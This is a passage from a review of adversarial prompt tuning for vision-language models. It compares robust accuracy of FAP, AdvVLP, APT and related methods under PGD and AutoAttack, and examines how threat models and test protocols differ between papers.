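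### The same prompts under AutoAttack

Zhou and colleagues also ran AutoAttack's two gradient attacks on the ImageNet-trained prompts. These averages cover ImageNet and the ten other datasets:

| Method (standard encoder) | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvVP | 12.52 | 5.46 | 1.99 |
| AdvVLP | 16.98 | 13.95 | 9.43 |
| AdvMaPLe | 17.40 | 14.27 | 9.56 |
| FAP | 17.41 | 14.45 | 10.23 |
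| AdvVLP with FAP's loss | 17.77 | 15.07 | 10.71 |

FAP leads AdvMaPLe by 0.01 points at 1/255 and 0.67 at 4/255. The last row isolates the effect of the loss, which adds 0.8 points to AdvVLP at 1/255 and 1.3 at 4/255. Most of this gain comes from EuroSAT, where the loss raises robust accuracy from 4.9% to 12.7% at 1/255 and from 0.3% to 9.1% at 4/255. A score that stays near 10% while the budget quadruples again suggests that the model predicts nearly the same class for every image. Without EuroSAT, the loss adds 0.1 points at 1/255 and 0.5 at 4/255.

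FAP may also be less robust than the large visual prompt under AutoAttack. On the ten datasets other than ImageNet, FAP fell from 25.1% under PGD to 17.8% under AutoAttack, while the small AdvVP fell only from 13.0% to 12.7%. The large AdvVP matched FAP under PGD, but Zhou and colleagues report no AutoAttack result for it. If its score drops as little as the small version's, it is clearly more robust than FAP.

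In transfer from ImageNet, FAP's loss keeps a small advantage in natural accuracy and almost none in robustness. The loss helps most when the prompts are trained on a few images of the same classes used for testing, where it prevents failed runs. But the evidence for that advantage comes mainly from PGD attacks. FAP had no consistent lead over independent joint prompts in the earlier AutoAttack comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and in *TAME*.

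### What knowing the prompts gives an attacker

An attacker with only the image encoder can push an image's embedding away from its starting point, but doesn't know which direction leads to another class. An attacker who also has the text encoder can guess a direction by writing ordinary class sentences and aiming at their embeddings. With the learned prompts as well, the attacker can compute exactly how each pixel affects the score that determines the predicted class.

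Suppose that raising each of three pixel values by one unit changes the margin between the right class and its rival by 3, −2 and 1 respectively. An attacker who knows the prompts moves each value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction and cuts the margin by $6\epsilon$. An attacker who relies on hand-written text might get the second sign wrong and cut the margin by only $(3-2+1)\epsilon = 2\epsilon$, which is two-thirds less.

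An attacker who doesn't know the text prompt lacks only the class vectors, but one who doesn't know the image prompt also lacks the encoder's response to each pixel and so computes gradients for a different network. A test that withholds the prompts could therefore overstate the robustness of joint methods more than that of text-only methods. Li, Guan and colleagues measured this effect only for text prompts, and it would be useful to repeat their test with image prompts.

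Keeping the prompts secret is a weak defence, because an attacker could train similar prompts on similar images or use only the model's output scores, as one of AutoAttack's four attacks does. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything, including the prompts, which they call the "on-the-fly" setting. They also tested AdvPT in this setting. AdvPT is a text method that trains on stored attacks made without the prompts, and this training gave much less protection against attacks that use them. With 16 images per class at 4/255, AdvPT scored 13.1% under PGD and APT scored 20.3%, although AdvPT had slightly higher natural accuracy.

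### Comparing numbers across papers

The same method can get very different scores under different test conditions. The main differences are:

| Tests by | Encoder | Training attack | PGD test | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | standard | 2 steps, mostly at 1/255 | 100 steps | two gradient attacks |
| Liu and colleagues, re-run | standard | 2 steps at 1/255 | 10 steps | – |
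| Chen and colleagues (ADAPT) | robust | 3 steps at 1/255 or 4/255 | 100 steps | all four attacks |
| Zhao and colleagues | robust | 3 steps at 4/255 | 100 steps | all four attacks |

The attack budget and the encoder affect these results most. FAP scored 38.05% on base classes in the original tests and 27.96% in ADAPT's tests, which used a robust encoder but a budget four times as large, so the drop doesn't show that the robust encoder made FAP worse. At 1/255, the robust encoder raised the figure to 57.27%. It is also unclear whether Zhou and colleagues retrained their prompts for each budget in the AutoAttack table. A prompt trained at 4/255 would normally hold up better at that budget than one trained at 1/255.

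The number of steps seems to matter less than the kind of attack. In the re-run, each PGD step is as large as the whole budget. If the attack starts from the normal image, every pixel value can only end up at the bottom, middle or top of its allowed range. More and smaller steps search more finely, but the results on ImageNet hardly differ:

| Trained on ImageNet, 1/255 | 10-step PGD, re-run (%) | PGD-100, original (%) | AutoAttack, original (%) |
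| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvVP | 13.62 | 12.77 | 10.64 |
| AdvVLP | 22.38 | 22.10 | 12.99 |
| AdvMaPLe | 22.40 | 21.90 | 13.01 |
| FAP | 22.33 | 22.90 | 13.95 |

AutoAttack, by contrast, removes about 40% of the joint methods' robustness.

Liu and colleagues re-ran the older prompt methods only for their ImageNet transfer results. Their base-to-new and AutoAttack comparisons reuse the numbers that Zhou and colleagues published, so the matching figures aren't independent confirmation. In the base-to-new averages, they also swap the figures for AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe.

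TeCoA also refers to more than one encoder. With hand-written text, the one that Yang and colleagues used has 38.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255, while the one that Liu and colleagues list has 18.9%, even under a weaker attack. Joint prompts trained from a standard encoder reach 22%, which is above the second TeCoA encoder but far below the first, so whether they beat TeCoA depends on which encoder is used.

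Papers that share a protocol can report very similar results. APT's 16-shot average at 4/255 is 20.2% in the tests by Yang and colleagues and 20.3% in those by Zhao and colleagues. But results for CAPT and FAP on ImageNet at 4/255 differ widely, even though the two methods use similar losses, have deep prompts on both the image and text sides, and started from a TeCoA encoder. CAPT reached 61.0% natural and 21.7% robust accuracy, while FAP reached 40.3% and 12.1% in ADAPT's tests. CAPT has eight times as many prompt tokens and uses a frozen CLIP as a guide, but the guide's measured contribution is too small to explain the gap. Running both methods from the same encoder weights would show whether the rest of the gap comes from the prompts.
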